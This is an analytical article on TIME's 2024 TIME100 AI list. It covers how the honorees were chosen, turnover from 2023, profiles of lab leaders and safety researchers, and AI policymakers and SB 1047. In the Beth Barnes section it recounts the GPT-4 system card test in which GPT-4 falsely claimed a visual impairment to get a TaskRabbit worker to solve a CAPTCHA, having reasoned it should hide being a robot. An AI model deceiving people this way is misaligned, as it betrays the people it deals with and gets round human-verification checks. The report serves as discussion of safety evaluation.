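# The TIME100 AI list of 2024 and its reception

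## How TIME chose the list and how it differed from 2023

The TIME100 AI is an annual list of the 100 people the American news magazine TIME considers most influential in artificial intelligence. It grew out of the TIME100, the magazine's older list of the world's most influential people. TIME published the first AI edition on 7 September 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and the second on 5 September 2024. TIME calls the people on the list honorees and writes a short profile of each. It groups them under four headings (Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers) but does not rank them.

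Fifteen journalists, Bergengruen, Booth and colleagues (2024), wrote the profiles for the 2024 edition. The profiles also ran in the print issue of 16 September as *The 100 Most Influential People in Artificial Intelligence*. The youngest honoree was Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old who campaigns for victims of deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, videos or voice recordings of real people). The oldest was Andrew Yao, a 77-year-old computer scientist in China. The list also included chief executives, civil servants, a US senator, a comedian and a film star.

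### The selection process

Sam Jacobs, TIME's editor-in-chief, wrote in a letter published with the list that editors and correspondents led by Emma Barker and Ayesha Javed had interviewed their sources and consulted people from the 2023 list (TIME, 2024). In a press release, TIME (2024) added that its staff had asked industry leaders and "dozens of expert sources" for nominations.

TIME chose the 2023 list, its first, in much the same way under a different editor, Naina Bajekal. Jacobs (2023), in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, wrote that the staff spent months collecting recommendations, narrowed hundreds of nominations to 100 people and interviewed nearly all of them. Bajekal said the editors wanted industry leaders at the front of the boom, outsiders grappling with the ethics of AI, and innovators around the world trying to use it on social problems. These criteria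 call for a varied list rather than the 100 most powerful people, so an editor who follows them will pass over the fifth-most-important executive at a large company in favour of someone less powerful who does something else.

TIME published no scoring method in either year, so nobody outside the magazine can rerun the selection or find out who narrowly missed the list. The published descriptions do show that the names came from the magazine's own contacts, the industry, and (in 2024) earlier honorees. This procedure is probably good at finding people whom insiders consider important, but it will be worse at finding people whose influence those insiders can't see or would rather not acknowledge.

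### Jacobs's reading of the year

Jacobs also wrote in the 2024 letter that start-up labs building the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, had dominated in 2023, but that a few technology giants had the outsize influence in 2024. Start-ups need enormous amounts of money and computing power to keep improving their models, and Jacobs argued that they would have neither without the giants.

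He opened with two conversations from the same day. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told him that bringing AI to the company's billions of users was among its biggest improvements in 20 years. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who runs the private messaging service Signal, was alarmed that so much of AI depends on the infrastructure and decisions of a handful of companies.

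The letter's other theme is AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, two months after the first list came out, but he soon returned. Several of the company's senior safety staff then left, and OpenAI set up a new safety committee. Jacobs wrote that safety concerns "animate many of the individuals" on the 2024 list.

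The names fit his account of the giants. Pichai, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta all appeared for the first time in 2024. So did several people who make chips or the machines that make them. The 2023 list had two people from the chip industry, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sandra Rivera of Intel. The 2024 list had at least six: Huang again, C.C. Wei of TSMC, Lisa Su of AMD, Christophe Fouquet of ASML, Jonathan Ross of Groq and Andrew Feldman of Cerebras. This is weak confirmation, though, because the magazine that interpreted the year this way also picked the names, and editors who believe compute is the year's main story will look for people who supply it.

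### The four headings

TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) has 97 entries for 100 people because three entries are pairs: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, the philanthropists Romesh and Sunil Wadhwani, and the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The 2023 counts in the table below come from the list printed in the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune, plus Huang, whom the newspaper omitted and TIME lists under Leaders. The 2024 counts come from Wu's *TIME reveals the 2024 TIME100 AI list highlighting key figures* (2024). Counting the names in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024) gives the same totals for Leaders and Innovators, but the totals for the other two categories come only from Wu.

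| Heading | People in 2023 | People in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 25 | 15 |
| Innovators | 23 | 25 |
| Shapers | 27 | 36 |
| Thinkers | 25 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The number of company leaders on the list appears to have changed little. The Daily Tribune reported 43 corporate leaders and founders on the 2023 list, and TIME's press release counted 40 chief executives, founders and co-founders on the 2024 one, though the two categories may not match exactly. The table doesn't show a shift away from company bosses and towards the people who try to steer them.

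The main change from 2023 was how TIME sorted people into categories, and readers can't infer its rule from the results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was a Leader in 2023, but the partial list published by the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (2024) has him as a Shaper. Mustafa Suleyman went from Leader to Innovator even though he had moved to a bigger company. The Innovators also include Su and Fouquet, who run two of the most important firms in the chip industry, and Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission at the time. The 15 Leaders include Sasha Luccioni, who leads climate work at the AI company Hugging Face.

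Nine of the 23 people in the Innovators category in 2023 were writers, artists, musicians or filmmakers, including the science-fiction author Ted Chiang and the singer Grimes. In 2024 the category had 25 people, and only the artist Lawrence Lek and the comedian Willonius Hatcher came from these fields. Many of the places went instead to people from chip companies and medical start-ups.

### Who came back and who did not

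Nine of the 2024 honorees had also been on the 2023 list, and the other 91 were new. TIME's press release names six of the nine: Altman, Dario Amodei, Huang, Suleyman, Demis Hassabis (who runs the AI lab Google DeepMind) and Yoshua Bengio (a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind current AI). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Jan Leike also appear on both lists. Leike works on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

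The ninth person to return is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Princeton University's *TIME magazine’s TIME100 Artificial Intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023) includes him among the alumni on the first list, and Bergengruen's *Eric Schmidt* (2024) profiles him for the second. Schmidt fills the last of the nine places, so Whittaker can't have been among those who returned. Jacobs's 2024 letter introduces her as a TIME100 AI honoree, but she received that honor in 2023.

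Of the nine people who returned from the 2023 list, five had been Leaders, three Thinkers and one a Shaper, while no Innovators returned. Three of the nine had since changed employers: Suleyman had gone from the start-up Inflection AI to Microsoft, Leike from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Sutskever from OpenAI to his own new company, Safe Superintelligence. These moves lend some support to Jacobs's view that the field changes fast.

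The departures include many of the people a newcomer to the subject would hear about first. Among advocates of AI safety, the list lost:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essay in TIME in March 2023 had come up at a White House press briefing
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley
- Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
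- Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety

It also lost Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Joy Buolamwini, critics who concentrate on harms that AI systems already do, such as discrimination. Three of the best-known scientists in the field went too: Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li. (So did Elon Musk, whose absence Herzlich (2024), in *No ‘Time’ for Musk*, treated as a snub.)

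The 2024 list still covered the subjects these people work on. In safety, it included Bengio, Leike, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities (TIME, *Beth Barnes*, 2024). Critics of the industry included Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. The editors had changed the representatives of both camps, but it is hard to argue that they had lost interest in either.

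The people who left the list were still important. Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics a month after the list appeared. But the list did include Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper, who shared in the chemistry prize the same week.

### What the turnover measures

Jacobs called the 91 new names "an indication of just how quickly this field is changing." If 91 of every 100 influential people in the field really lost their place each year, the average stay would be about 13 months (1/0.91 years). That seems too short, given that Pichai, for example, had by then run Google for nine years.

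A simpler explanation is that TIME was looking for new people. In the same paragraph of the letter, Jacobs wrote that the editors consulted their sources and last year's honorees to find "the best new additions to our community of AI leaders," and TIME repeated the phrase at the top of the list. By September 2024 TIME had gathered honorees in San Francisco and Dubai and was planning further meetings in San Francisco and London. It also spoke of continuing to grow the group, which meant naming people who weren't already in it.

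If the editors did prefer new names, one would expect to find the same organisations on both lists with different people standing for them. That is what happened in a number of cases:

| Organisation | On the 2023 list | Among those on the 2024 list |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Kevin Scott, Jaime Teevan, Kalika Bali | Satya Nadella |
| Meta | Yann LeCun | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Salesforce | Clara Shih | Silvio Savarese |
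| Cohere | Aidan Gomez | Sara Hooker |
| Hugging Face | Clément Delangue, Margaret Mitchell | Sasha Luccioni |
| European Commission | Margrethe Vestager | Thierry Breton |
| US Congress | Anna Eshoo, Ted Lieu | Martin Heinrich |

Many of the new names were already powerful. Nadella had led Microsoft for ten years, Su had led AMD since 2014, and Yao had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 2000. If the largest companies mattered more in 2024 than in 2023, that might explain why Zuckerberg joined the list, since 机器之心 ranked Meta's Llama models among the strongest from outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It does not explain why Cohere's head of research replaced its chief executive, or why one European commissioner replaced another.

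Some of the turnover reflects changes in the field. Elizabeth Kelly directed the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models that did not exist when the first list came out. Helen Toner had sat on the OpenAI board that fired Altman. Albert Gu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, introduced Mamba in December 2023 as a rival to the Transformer, the design behind most language models. An editor working in September 2023 would have had little or no reason to choose any of them. The dispute is over how many of the 91 were like Gu in this respect, and how many, like Nadella, could already have been chosen in 2023. TIME has never said whom it would have chosen without a preference for new names, so nobody can give a firm number.

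For the 2025 list, TIME (2025) described a similar procedure (months of research, recommendations from industry leaders and experts) and kept the four headings. *How We Chose the TIME100 AI 2025* (2025) again presented the turnover as a sign of rapid change, noting that only 16 honorees had appeared before. Nine had returned in 2024, but the 91 people added that year had increased the pool of past honorees from 100 to 191, so the share who returned was 8.4% in 2025, against 9% the year before. The similar rates are what one would expect if the editors applied the same policy twice, though a field that changed at a steady rate would give the same result, and there are only two data points.

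Musk was one of the 16. The Harvard Gazette's *Latanya Sweeney on Time magazine's list* (2025) names him among the honorees, along with Altman and Zuckerberg. He was on the list in 2023, absent in 2024 and back in 2025. It is implausible that he lost his influence in 2024 and regained it a year later, so a place on the list does not measure influence.

Another possibility is that AI has far more than 100 people of roughly similar influence, in which case two careful lists drawn up in the same week would also differ a great deal. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same method can be applied to the lists, with the 2023 honorees as the marked animals. Nine of them were among the 100 people on the 2024 list, which implies a population of 100 × 100 / 9, or about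 1,100 people. The first two lists named 191 different people, 16 of whom were among the 100 on the 2025 list, which gives 191 × 100 / 16, or about 1,200. These estimates are very rough, because a preference for new names raises them and near-automatic choices like Altman, who was on all three lists, lower them. But a stable group of about a thousand people with nearly equal influence would be enough to produce 91 new names, even if nobody's influence changed that year.

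## The profiles of lab leaders and safety researchers

If about a thousand people had a similar claim to a place on the list, TIME's writers had to explain in the profiles why the magazine picked these ones. Many of their explanations involve OpenAI. At least six of the Thinkers had left the company or its board: Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, Helen Toner, Chris Olah, Beth Barnes and Daniel Kokotajlo. TIME gives Toner and Kokotajlo only their former OpenAI positions as titles.

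### The crisis at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive (Fortune, 2023). Four board members, including Toner and Sutskever, had voted to remove Altman, saying only that he had "not been consistently candid" with them.

*Helen Toner* (Perrigo, 2024) describes how Altman's allies pressed for his return amid the silence that followed his firing. They included venture capitalists, Microsoft (OpenAI's biggest investor) and most of OpenAI's employees, who had a financial reason because their shares seemed likely to lose most or all of their value. Sutskever reportedly gave in to pressure from colleagues and reversed his vote. Five days after the firing, Altman had his job back, and three of the four people who had voted against him agreed to leave the board.

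Sutskever and Leike jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems under human control even if they became more intelligent than people. In May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving and said he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can). Leike resigned within days, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team, according to Bloomberg, and would fold its work into wider research.

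The evidence only partly supports treating these events as one long dispute over safety that first the board and then the researchers lost. Goldman and Kahn wrote that board members had disagreed about safety, but the allegations Toner made in 2024 are mainly about Altman's honesty. She said he had not told the board about possible conflicts of interest from his financial ties to OpenAI's startup fund, had given it inaccurate information about safety processes, and had lied to other members in an attempt to push her out. Even her allegation about safety processes is about what he told the board, not how dangerous the models were. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, rejected her claims and wrote that an independent review had found no improper conduct by Altman.

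### Four profiles of one crisis

TIME spread this story over four profiles, and readers need all four to follow it. Billy Perrigo wrote three of them, and Harry Booth wrote the one on Leike.

TIME's *Sam Altman* (2024) presents the firing as a setback in a successful career. Perrigo writes that Altman went on to launch several products, including a voice assistant, and sought up to $7 trillion from investors to manufacture chips. Perrigo leaves out the dispute with the actor Scarlett Johansson over the voice assistant, but he devotes a full paragraph to the case against Altman. Altman held no equity in OpenAI but had large private stakes in many companies that worked with or bought from it. Whistleblowers had asked the US financial regulator to investigate OpenAI's restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Altman said he had not known of a clause that would stop departing employees from selling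 their equity, and Taylor said the board knew about all of Altman's investments.

Perrigo writes there that the board accused Altman of being dishonest. That is a stronger accusation than the board's phrase about candour, which Perrigo quotes exactly in the Toner profile.

Toner is an odd choice for a list of influential people because she is on it for a fight she lost. Perrigo argues that the defeat turned her from an obscure AI governance expert at Georgetown University into someone policymakers consult. Toner said that more senior officials had asked for her views in 2024 than in any earlier year. She tells them that companies can't regulate themselves because their promises are unenforceable without outside oversight. She doesn't endorse a particular bill and would rather governments try different rules and revise them as they learn what works.

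TIME's *Ilya Sutskever* (2024) covers Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever announced in June 2024. He wants the company to develop advanced AI away from the market so that it does not get stuck in a "competitive rat race". Perrigo, who wrote the profile, points out that it is at least the third company, after OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders thought they could build superintelligent AI more safely than their rivals, and that the race has so far only sped up with each new entrant. Sutskever declined to be interviewed.

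Booth's TIME profile *Jan Leike* (2024) focuses more on Leike's research, which he continued at Anthropic, than on the quarrel. Leike told Booth that he did not mind which company won.

### Altman in 2023 and 2024

A year earlier, TIME had centered its profile of Altman on his belief that people can cope with increasingly powerful AI if companies release it safely and in small steps. "We can manage this," he told the magazine in May 2023. TIME judged that events had proved him right so far, because people had learned to use ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4, and governments had begun to discuss rules.

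This was thin evidence even then, because the same profile described future AI systems that could make complex plans, deceive their users and operate without human oversight, and society had not yet had to adapt to any of those. By 2024 the question was whether society could trust Altman rather than whether it could manage AI. Perrigo wrote that Altman's claim to be developing AI for the good of humanity had come under greater scrutiny since the firing, but still expected him to stay.

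A reader who follows only one person's profiles can miss a lot, as TIME's coverage of an OpenAI pledge shows. In 2023 TIME credited OpenAI with devoting 20% of its computing power to superalignment, the control of superintelligent AI. Altman's 2024 profile does not mention the pledge, but Sutskever's and Leike's do, and Leike complains that the team struggled to get the computing power it needed. Booth also reports that in August 2024 Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company". This commitment is looser than the original, because a company can count a great deal of ordinary product testing as safety work.

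Murati, whom TIME had listed among the Innovators, announced her resignation on 25 September 2024, less than three weeks after the list appeared. Brice (2024) called the resignation a surprise and noted that much of OpenAI's old guard had already left.

### Amodei, Hassabis, Pichai and Zuckerberg

TIME's writers questioned the heads of OpenAI's rivals to very different degrees.

In *Dario Amodei*, Perrigo (2024) credits Anthropic's chief executive with helping establish the scaling laws, the observation that neural networks get reliably better as developers add data and computing power. That finding gave companies the confidence to spend enormous sums on new models. Amodei worries that people could lose control of advanced AI, or use it to make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. But he argues that labs must build and study the most powerful models to learn how to make them safe.

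Perrigo comments that the argument may be true but is also good for business, and that Anthropic expected almost $850 million in revenue in 2024. A profit motive is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. Perrigo makes a more damaging objection in Sutskever's profile: if each new safety-minded lab speeds up the race, the downsides of Amodei's strategy include everything his competitors do in response. In Anthropic's favour, Perrigo notes that it was the first company to say publicly that it had given the UK's AI Safety Institute early access to a model for testing.

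The profile of Google DeepMind's chief is much gentler. Pillay (2024), in *Demis Hassabis*, recounts a 20-year plan, begun in 2010, to create AGI, and the successes along the way: a system that beat the best human players of the board game Go, another that predicts the structures of proteins, and models that reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The only doubts come from Hassabis, who said that AGI would probably need further breakthroughs and that it matters how people use the technology. The lab took the name Google DeepMind in 2023, when it merged with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory, and not when Google bought it in 2014, as Pillay says. The protein work brought Hassabis and Jumper their share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

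Pichai faced the hardest questioning, in an 11-question interview. In *Sundar Pichai*, Perrigo (2024) credited Google's scientists with many of the breakthroughs behind current AI and asked why ChatGPT came from somebody else. Pichai replied that Google had not built the first search engine, browser or email service either. Perrigo also asked about publishers losing readers to AI summaries, artists who object to companies training AI on their work, and a judge's ruling in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Pichai said Google would appeal the ruling.

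When asked about false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries Google now places above its search results, Pichai put the rate at "let's say, one in 10 million". He did not say what he was counting or how Google had measured it, and the interviewer did not ask.

Perrigo's (2024) profile of Meta's chief executive, *Mark Zuckerberg*, is a comeback story centred on openness. After Meta's market value fell from $1.07 trillion in 2021 to $240 billion in November 2022, Zuckerberg reorganised the company around AI. He published the weights of Meta's Llama models (the numbers that make up a trained neural network) so that outsiders could build on them, which put pressure on rivals who charge for access to their models. Perrigo's reservations are that US regulators had accused Meta of monopolistic practices elsewhere, and that Llama's licences were too restrictive for some advocates of open-source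 software.

These are complaints that Meta was not open enough. Many safety researchers have the opposite worry, because a company can't recall weights once it has published them or stop people from removing the safeguards. Perrigo does not raise this concern, although it follows from the dangers he describes in Amodei's profile.

### What the safety researchers work on

Leike works on scalable oversight, which means finding ways to help people give better feedback on AI models' answers to complex tasks. Developers train chatbots partly on such feedback, and this method fails when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Leike expects that smaller AI models, which people have reason to trust, will eventually do much of the work of aligning larger ones. But a smaller model may also miss what a more capable one is doing.

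Olah studies mechanistic interpretability, which Fortune (2026) describes as an attempt to reverse-engineer AI models. A neural network has no readable code for telling a whisker from a tail, only a vast quantity of numbers, so Olah looks for groups of artificial neurons that work together and traces how they affect the output. Perrigo (2024) reports in *Chris Olah* that in May 2024 Olah's team at Anthropic found groups inside a large language model that correspond to concepts and activities such as recognising scam emails. The researchers could also change what the model did by switching these groups on or off. This is better evidence than a correlation because it suggests that the neurons help cause the behaviour. Olah cautioned that knowing whether a model is really safe, or only looks safe, would take a lot more progress.

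Amanda Askell, a philosopher, leads the team that shapes the character of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Amanda Askell*, Perrigo (2024) writes that she tuned it to admit when it is unsure, to discuss ideas without bias, and to tell people that it has no feelings or self-awareness. Critics say that human-like chatbots encourage inappropriate relationships and give people a false idea of how the technology works. Askell answers that a robotic manner is also dangerous, because people may treat a chatbot that sounds like a machine as an authority. Perrigo calls this a bet, which seems right. Researchers could measure whether users check Claude's answers more often when it sounds human, but he cites no such measurement.

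Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about the future. More than 2,700 people who had recently published in leading venues answered her latest survey, whose results came out in January 2024. They predicted when AI would manage 39 tasks and said how worried they were about 11 harmful scenarios. Pillay (2024) reports in *Katja Grace* that a majority put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5% or more.

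Pillay overstates two of the results. He writes that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, but Grace's paper reports broad agreement. He also says that respondents gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at almost every task by 2027, a decade earlier than in the previous survey. In the paper, the big shift is in the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance, which moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

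In *Yoshua Bengio*, Pillay (2024) describes Bengio as one of the most-cited researchers in AI and as deeply concerned about the dangers of future systems. His colleagues therefore can't easily dismiss him as an outsider when he warns about the technology. In 2024 he also chaired an international scientific report on AI safety. In TIME's profile for the 2023 list, also titled *Yoshua Bengio*, he doubted that anyone could bring the risks to zero but thought that cutting them by a factor of 10 would be well worth doing.

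### Beth Barnes and the TaskRabbit worker

Barnes looks for signs that AI models can deceive people, copy themselves or avoid shutdown. Booth opens her profile with an experiment in which GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker grew suspicious and asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a visual impairment. TIME says that METR, Barnes's nonprofit, ran the experiment.

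The quoted excuse matches the GPT-4 system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the model in March 2023. The name of the tester does not. The system card credits Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, where Barnes led the evaluations team. That team became a separate organisation and took the name METR later in 2023. So Booth has the right people and the wrong institution, and the effect is to remove Christiano's organisation from its best-known experiment. (Even the Vox article to which TIME links for the story has the centre's name in its address.)

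More seriously, the profile leaves out the evidence for Booth's claim that GPT-4 can "purposely" deceive people. A false answer alone doesn't show purpose, since language models often produce false statements by mistake. But according to the system card, when the testers prompted the model to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. Without that detail, a sceptical reader of the profile can't tell whether the false answer was deliberate.

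Booth does mention that the researchers had to give GPT-4 a hint, and he concludes that "today's best models" could not get far on their own. This fits the system card, which reports that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources without help. But the testers had worked with early versions of GPT-4 at least a year and a half before the profile came out, so the experiment provided little evidence about the best models of September 2024.

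The rest of the profile covers Barnes's influence on policy. In 2023 she worked with Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge to pause development at certain thresholds until the company has suitable tests and safeguards. Other labs adopted similar frameworks. In Amodei's profile, Perrigo credits the policy to Anthropic without mentioning Barnes. Barnes told Booth that she left OpenAI partly to be an independent voice, and that regulation would eventually be necessary.

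When the list came out, METR was working closely with OpenAI and other leading developers, and with the British and American AI safety institutes, according to TIME. Barnes still worried that AI might advance faster than anyone's ability to test it reliably.

### Cari Tuna and the money behind safety research

One of the largest philanthropic funders of AI safety research is Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Of the $3 billion it had donated by 2024, roughly $400 million (about 13%) went to AI, according to TIME's *Cari Tuna* (2024). In 2015, it made its first donation of more than $1 million towards reducing the risks of advanced AI. Tuna and Moskovitz also backed AI labs, with a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 and an investment in Anthropic in 2021.

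Critics object that in spending this money Open Philanthropy prioritises extreme dangers, such as AI that helps terrorists or escapes human control, over existing harms, such as bias. Tuna replied by email that "Today's AI biases foreshadow tomorrow's critical risks" and that she was proud to support research into how AI systems work and how to make them reliable. Her argument has some merit, because a method for finding out why a model treats people unfairly might also reveal why it deceives them. But the critics are objecting to how Open Philanthropy divides its money, and neither Tuna nor TIME says how much of the $400 million went to work on present harms.

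Open Philanthropy also provides most of the funding for the Tarbell Fellowship, a programme for young journalists through which Booth and Pillay joined TIME. The magazine discloses this and says it maintains editorial independence from both the fellowship and Open Philanthropy. Between them, Booth and Pillay wrote the profiles of Leike, Barnes, Hassabis, Grace and Bengio, while Tuna's is credited to "TIME Staff". The softest of the two reporters' profiles is the one of Hassabis, who runs a division of Google and does not need grants. If the funding had influenced them, one would expect them to have gone easy on the safety researchers instead.

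## The profiles of policymakers and critics of the industry

Helen Toner and Beth Barnes both told TIME that AI companies need rules from outside. The 2024 list also included officials who could write such rules. It appeared two months before an American presidential election, and four of its officials (Elizabeth Kelly, Gina Raimondo, Arati Prabhakar and Lina Khan) owed their posts to President Joe Biden.

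### Three profiles and one executive order

Congress had passed no general law on AI by September 2024, so the main statement of American AI policy was an executive order that Biden had signed in October 2023. TIME's writers connect three honorees to the order. Booth suggests in *Arati Prabhakar* that it might not have happened without Prabhakar, Biden's top technology adviser, who showed him ChatGPT six months before he signed it. They had the chatbot explain an obscure legal case as if to a first grader and then turn it into a song, and Biden immediately asked about the risks. TIME's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024) describes Kelly as one of the order's lead drafters. Pillay (2024) observes in *Gina Raimondo* that the order made the Commerce Department, which Raimondo led, central to US policy on AI.

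The strong form of the claim about Prabhakar is hard to believe. The White House published a blueprint for an "AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. By the spring of 2023, the chatbot was so famous that someone else would have shown it to the president.

Kelly told TIME that AI safety covers privacy and fake content as well as threats to national security. She denied that safety slows innovation, saying that "safety enables trust, which enables adoption, which enables innovation." That is a doubtful description of the market, because ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users before her institute published its first test of a model, and customers can't tell whether a chatbot would help a stranger build a weapon.

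TIME pressed Kelly on the institute's resources and its political future. Reporters had found mould, leaks and pests in the offices of NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute. Kelly said she had the resources she needed, though senators from both parties had told her that the $10 million they gave the institute should have been $100 million. Asked what a Trump presidency would mean, she called the science of AI safety "fundamentally bipartisan" and pointed to a pending bill that would formally authorise the institute. The institute was vulnerable because it existed only by executive decision.

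Raimondo had stronger policy tools. She was giving billions of dollars to chip manufacturers, and her department restricted chip exports to China. In February 2024, she told an audience that America would make about 20% of the world's most advanced logic chips by 2030, up from none. Pillay credits the administration with securing voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, the kind of promise Toner considers unenforceable. Raimondo said the real solution to abuses of AI "is technology".

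Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019. Chow writes in *Martin Heinrich* that other senators began asking him what the caucus was once ChatGPT made AI urgent. Heinrich helped write a Senate roadmap for AI policy and co-wrote bills on research funding, the use of journalists' work and AI's environmental impact. None of the bills became law before the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. He said it would be unwise to delay guardrails as legislators had with social media.

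### Khan and Cardell on competition

Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law. TIME's *Lina Khan* (2024) calls her one of the most prominent people combating AI harms. As evidence, it cites an inquiry into Google, Amazon and Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, a proposal for new protections against deepfakes, and several warnings, including one that companies might break antitrust law by training models on artists' or news sites' work without consent. None of these is a finished case, and the profile would have been stronger if it had included one the FTC had won, such as its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. In December 2023 the FTC barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

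Sarah Cardell, Khan's counterpart in Britain, runs the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). TIME's *Sarah Cardell* presents the CMA as a regulator that prepared early, with a unit of data scientists dating from 2019. In its review of the AI market, the CMA found a web of more than 90 partnerships involving big technology firms. The CMA was also using its merger powers to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. By March 2025 it had decided that neither deal qualified for a full merger investigation.

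TIME reports that AI labs responded positively to the work of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). This praise is ambiguous because the CMA's job includes stopping some of the labs' deals. Two months after the list appeared, in the CMA's *Supporting growth and unlocking the opportunities of AI* (2024), Cardell described competition as foundational to the British government's growth mission. Her emphasis had shifted in line with the government's desire for faster growth.

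### Breton, Gill and the Chinese honorees

Thierry Breton was the European commissioner responsible for the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. In *Thierry Breton*, Serhan describes him as a former technology executive and French finance minister who had written science fiction in the 1980s. Breton called himself an "honest broker" in the final negotiations between the European Parliament, the Commission and the member states, which lasted 38 hours. Serhan doesn't quote anyone who disputes that description or dislikes the law.

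She calls the AI Act the world's first AI law. But Campbell, in *Zhang Linghan*, says that China was the first country with binding rules on AI, beginning with recommendation algorithms in 2021. Both can be right if "law" means a single act covering AI as a whole, because China had regulated one kind of system at a time.

Zhuang Rongwen, who directs the Cyberspace Administration of China, is the only regulator among TIME's 15 Leaders. TIME's *Zhuang Rongwen* describes his dilemma of having to censor chatbots whose answers are unpredictable without crippling the companies that make them. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require developers to get government approval before releasing a model to the public and to uphold "Core Socialist Values". The government had approved more than 40 Chinese language models by the time of the profile. Zhuang's agency fined the ride-hailing company Didi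 $1.2 billion in 2022 for breaking data security laws. His place among the Leaders is easy to defend because no Western official on the list could block a chatbot's release in advance.

Zhang is a law professor who advises two Chinese ministries and sits on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Campbell credits her with much of China's progress on regulation and says that China had circulated a draft of a comprehensive AI law with her as first author. The draft was a proposal by a group of legal scholars, not a government text, so it is weaker evidence of her influence than Campbell implies.

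Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, wants the UN to lead global AI governance. He spent decades in arms control and told TIME that the traditional toolkit of treaties falls short for AI. In his TIME profile, he recalls talks in the mid-1950s at which the United States and the Soviet Union missed a chance to prevent their arms race. He saw a similar opportunity in 2024, because the UN had adopted two AI resolutions by consensus, one proposed by the United States and the other by China. Gill proposed an international scientific panel to assess the technology regularly and without bias. The General Assembly created one in August 2025.

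Andrew Yao wanted stronger regulation, but TIME's *Andrew Yao* (2024) concentrates on his students, who founded companies such as Megvii and Pony.ai, and on the four AI institutes he has set up since 2018. The editor's letter (TIME, 2024) mentions that he called for an international regulatory body in the autumn of 2023. The statement he signed also asked for compulsory registration and audits of advanced systems, and for shutdown procedures. No government has agreed to an international body with such powers, but a California state senator soon tried to impose some of the same duties within the state.

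### Scott Wiener and SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill SB 1047 in February 2024. Semafor's *California leads in US efforts to rein in AI* asked him why it was needed when fear of lawsuits was already making companies careful. "We don't exactly know what the companies are doing," he replied. He said some labs took safety very seriously and others perhaps less so, and he thought trust could not replace a standard.

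The final bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, and to some expensive modified versions of them. No model then on the market clearly met both thresholds, although the largest labs expected to reach them soon. The bill addressed what it called critical harms, such as mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

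A developer would have had to take the following steps:

1. Before training, secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan.
2. Before release, test whether the model could cause or materially help to cause a critical harm, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable.
3. Afterwards, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

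The bill also protected whistleblowers and would have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

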